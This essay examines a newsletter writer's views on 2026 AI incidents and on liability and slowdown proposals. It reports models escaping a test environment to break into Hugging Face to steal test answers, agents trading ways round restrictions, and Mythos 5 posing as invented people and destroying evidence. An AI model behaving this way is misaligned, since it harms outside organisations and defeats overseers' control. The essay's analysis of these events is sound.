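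Reid estimates that open models take four months to catch up with closed ones, but defenders may take longer than that to repair their systems. When open models catch up, defenders gain a better tool, and so does every attacker who lacked access to the closed models. Hospitals and small councils that install updates slowly could be worse off than before. Open models can also help defenders. Memia reported that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in during July, Claude and other Western models refused to analyse the attack, so its staff used a Chinese open-weight model.

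Reid's reply is fairly persuasive for software, where "bugs get found and bugs get fixed", as he put it in August. It is much weaker for biological weapons. If an open model helped someone make a dangerous virus, a vaccine could take months to develop and longer to distribute, and other people's access to the same model would do little to protect them in the meantime.

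## The AI incidents of mid-2026: catastrophic risk and calls to slow down

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Issue 2026.30 of Memia called the episode "The great escape". The next issue reported that the attack involved 17,600 separate actions over four and a half days, or about one every 22 seconds. Security experts thought a capable person could have carried out each step, but not at that speed and scale. OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the breach and contacted the FBI.

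Anthropic soon disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then reported 19 rogue actions across 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, according to the summary in issue 2026.32 of Memia. In the most alarming case, it spent 34 hours trying to get harmful code into a public software project, posed as invented people, and destroyed evidence when challenged, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

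One run can include several rogue actions, so the AISI figure does not mean that 16% of runs went wrong. Anthropic's figure, about one in 47,000, covers only incidents that reached real organisations. Neither is a good estimate of how often an agent would misbehave in an ordinary office.

### "Primarily a PR exercise"

Reid was suspicious of the incidents from the start. In issue 2026.30 of Memia, he asked what members of the American elite with money in AI would do if talk of a crash spread just before the big stock market listings. His answer was "seize the news cycle (again)", and he told readers to approach that week's AI stories, including the breach, "with a raised eyebrow". In issue 2026.31 he called the incidents "primarily a PR exercise by OpenAI and Anthropic", with Hugging Face "latching on". He accepted that the threat to computer security had grown, but expected attack and defence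 simply to move faster.

The motive is plausible, since a break-in at a well-known technology company is a kind of advertisement for the model that did it, and Anthropic had waited more than 16 months to publish some of its cases. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, so OpenAI did not choose the timing. The publicity also brought legal risk. The European Commission opened talks with both companies just as it gained the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and 15 American state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence for a possible lawsuit.

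The AISI report, which Memia covered a week after Reid's remark, is even harder to explain as publicity, because the institute has no shares to sell. Reid may be right about how the companies used the incidents, but that does not make the incidents less serious.

### Alignment or infrastructure?

In issue 2026.32 Reid still called the escapes a "meme", but in a comment below the links he complained that people treat AI safety as an alignment problem when it is "equally — perhaps more urgently — an infrastructure and supply chain security problem".

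Alignment concerns what a model tries to do. Infrastructure security covers what the model can reach, such as the internet or passwords, and how quickly staff can spot trouble and stop a run. Supply-chain security covers the software and services that an organisation takes from others, where one bad component can harm everyone who installs it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems downloaded, including one at a security company. Either a well-aligned model or a properly sealed test environment would have prevented this.

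Several of the incidents support Reid. Anthropic and an outside testing company misunderstood each other and left an internet connection open. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, found a gap in a badly configured test network and used it to look up answers, but attacked nobody. Hugging Face's security tools detected suspicious signals but failed to escalate them. Companies can start fixing faults like these now, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model is aligned.

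Anthropic also described its incidents as failures of infrastructure, not alignment. That diagnosis is convenient for the company that trained the models, and Anthropic's own findings partly contradict it. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking, while a newer research model stopped voluntarily. The circumstances may have differed, but an open connection alone cannot explain why only one of them stopped.

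Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, put more of the blame on training. According to Memia's summary, he drew on an account that OpenAI's researchers gave at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. From May, agents in training left one another messages on a shared internal system, eventually hundreds of thousands. Some had impossible tasks, such as filling in spreadsheets without the internet access they needed, and they began to share ways around their restrictions. On 4 July the messages crashed the server. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had exploited but kept training the same models. Two days later the agents had rebuilt their message board, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

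Mowshowitz found those months of training and the decision to continue more scandalous than the break-in. At the end of July, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he had already said that OpenAI might need to stop work to solve "some severe misalignment problems".

The worry follows from how this kind of training works. A developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent scores well by breaking a rule and the scoring system misses it, the adjustment makes rule-breaking more likely too. The model can then carry the habit into other environments, where it will persist even if the first environment is repaired. The quick return of the message board fits this explanation, but poor repairs by OpenAI could also explain it. It is unclear from OpenAI's account how much of the behaviour the agents learned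 during those months and how much they brought with them.

Mowshowitz better explains why the trouble at OpenAI came back, while Reid better explains why nobody stopped it sooner. Their explanations overlap, because a leaky training system is an infrastructure fault that can produce a badly aligned model. Reid's "equally" is therefore reasonable. His "perhaps more urgently" is good advice for a company that has to secure its network this month, but less so for model developers, since each new generation of models is likely to be better at finding the gaps.

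Human approval is also a weaker barrier than it may seem. Memia described a browser game in which players had to approve or refuse an AI agent's requests, and they approved about a third of the malicious ones. According to Anthropic's data, users of its coding agent approved around 93% of requests. Most of those were presumably harmless, but users who approve nearly everything are not checking very closely.

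### The off switch

Reid has been more dismissive of the idea that people could completely lose control of AI. When a *New York Times* opinion piece argued for testing AI like a weapon because it could act beyond human restraint, he saw "a lot of assumptions" and replied, "Switch the data centre power off." In 2024 he had accepted that superintelligence could be an existential event. The two remarks don't strictly conflict, since today's models are not superintelligent, but the later one doesn't address most of what worried him in 2024.

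Governments can take a closed model offline. In June the US Commerce Department used export-control law to force two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for 19 days. But a shutdown only helps if someone knows when it is needed, and OpenAI found out about its own models' attack after the victim did. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 can't be shut down from one place.

After the breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies that earn more than US$500 million a year from AI to be able to shut a model down on government orders, with penalties of up to US$20 million a day for refusing. But the bill exempts structured tests, so it would not have covered the incident that prompted it.

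A catastrophe could also happen without a runaway model. Issue 2026.32 reported that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had used Evo 2, an open-source model trained on DNA, to design 16 new viruses that kill bacteria. The work may help doctors treat infections that resist antibiotics. Memia's summary warned that others could retrain such models on viruses that infect people, and cutting the power to one data centre would not prevent that.

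### When no user meant any harm

Reid's maxim "Judge the user, not the tech" is hard to apply to these incidents. His August remark that frontier models "can be used for both defence and offence" assumes that a person chooses between the two, but in the Hugging Face case the users were OpenAI's own testers, who only wanted a test score. One could fairly judge them for carelessness, but the maxim does not distinguish carelessness from malice.

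The law has a similar problem. In its summary of the liability debate, Memia explained that hacking offences require human intent, which is missing when an agent attacks someone on its own initiative. One proposal is strict liability, like that for dangerous animals. If a tiger escapes and injures a neighbour, its owner has to pay, however good the fence was. Yair Halberstadt went further in a post on the forum LessWrong, arguing that anyone who deploys a model should be liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves, in criminal as well as civil law.

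For the Hugging Face breach, either rule gives a fairly clear answer. OpenAI was running the models, so OpenAI should pay. (Hugging Face's chief executive had in fact demanded US$100 million worth of computing power instead of suing.)

The Australian gym booking is a much harder case. The man was using OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents, with Anthropic's Claude as the underlying model. When he asked the agent to put the other person back on the waiting list, it replied that it couldn't. Under Halberstadt's rule, the man might count as the deployer and face a criminal charge. A tiger's owner knows the animal is dangerous, but someone who asks an assistant to book a class has no such warning. Strict liability is easier to defend for companies, which can test their products and buy insurance. But a company that must pay for whatever its tests reveal may run fewer tests or publish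 less about them.

Reid asked "So who's liable?" and, in his comment on infrastructure, pointed readers to the item on dangerous animals. He endorsed neither proposal.

His maxim could still hold if "user" included the company that runs a model. OpenAI would then be to blame for the breach, which seems right. But to decide whether OpenAI had been careless, a court would need to know what its models were like and what the company knew about them, so it would have to judge the technology as well.

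### Doubts about slowing down

Reid's clearest comments on slowing AI development concern "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from AI employees in late July. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. According to an early count that Mowshowitz quoted, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz strongly backed the letter, although before the breach he had thought it was too early to force companies to slow down.

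Reid was "so cynical about this". He doubted that any Chinese company would want to join, and thought the letter could easily look like "protectionist theatre". He accepted that most signatories were sincere, but called them naïve and "conflicted" while they waited for their companies to go public.

His doubt about China is the most serious of these, because better tools for monitoring an agreement do not make anyone want to sign one. Such tools could still help if each side is willing to slow down but cannot check that the other is too. Dean Ball, who signed the letter and works at OpenAI, suggested starting with just the United States and China.

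Whether the charge of protectionism holds depends on the terms of a future agreement, which the letter leaves open. If only the leading companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would catch up. If every company had to stay at its present level, the American lead would become permanent, and Beijing would have good reason to refuse. The signatories' shares are also weaker evidence of bias than Reid implies, since a slowdown could reduce the shares' value.

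Below the item on the letter, Reid asked, "What is the 'frontier' anyway?" The question is fair, because any agreement would have to specify which models it covers. An earlier letter was more precise. It called for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, but not a halt to all AI research, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). More than 30,000 people signed it, yet The Guardian (2023) reported six months later that it had failed to bring about a pause. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, blamed a "race to the bottom" between companies. That failure supports Reid's scepticism about appeals to companies' goodwill, but it also supports the 2026 signatories' argument that no company would slow down alone.

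Reid was less definite about Astra, an OpenAI model. OpenAI said in August that it had paused Astra's development. Early tests suggested that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without help. This made it the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules. At that level, the rules restrict development as well as release. Press accounts differed on whether OpenAI had stopped work completely, and TechCrunch reported in its headline that the company was slowing it.

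Memia's summary ended with the question of whether the pause was "genuine safety governance or strategic positioning". Even if Reid wrote the question himself, it shows doubt rather than a verdict. The pause could well have been both, since OpenAI may have followed its rules and also enjoyed the attention. Critics noted that the rules are voluntary and that the chief executive can override them.

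Reid is not known to have commented on the 2023 letter. The newsletter directory Reletter lists Memia issue 2024.40 with "e/ac" and a snowflake in its title, which suggests that he wrote about accelerationism but not what he thought of it. His rejection of "unconstrained" acceleration in the 2024 review is better evidence of his view.

In July 2026, before the breach became public, issue 2026.27 of Memia covered two proposals for international bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted a US-led forum to set safety standards. The researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wanted binding limits first, then a body to verify them. Reid mocked Altman's separate offer of a stake in OpenAI to the US government, but gave no opinion on either safety plan. His comments from the summer came before OpenAI and Anthropic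 announced limits and delays on 30 November, so they don't show what he thinks of those measures.

### A national AI office

Several New Zealand academics shared Reid's doubts about a global agreement but drew a different conclusion. Mitchell (2026) collected their views in September in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*. Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer at Victoria University of Wellington, said he would "love to see" a global agreement to slow AI development but thought it unlikely in the current political climate. He said the Montreal Protocol had protected the ozone layer, but there was a clear alternative then and action cost much less. His colleague Kevin Shedlock thought "the cat is out of the bag".

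Cassandra Mudgway, who teaches law at the University of Canterbury, was slightly more hopeful and pointed out that rival states had agreed limits on nuclear technology. She also warned against centring the debate on the most advanced models. Sexualised deepfakes, fake images that disproportionately target women and girls, are already doing serious harm with existing technology.

Several of the experts wanted a national AI office to coordinate the work of government, universities and industry and to represent New Zealand abroad. Lensen also hoped the country would join other middle-sized powers in pushing for change. Reid puts more faith in open-source technology, and in August he was pessimistic about how much a small country could regulate.

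An office in Wellington could not stop a company in California from training a model, so his pessimism is justified on that point. But the companies sell their products in New Zealand, as Mudgway noted, and Parliament can decide who must pay when an agent damages a local business. An office with technical staff could help Parliament write that law, and could investigate incidents without relying on the companies' accounts.
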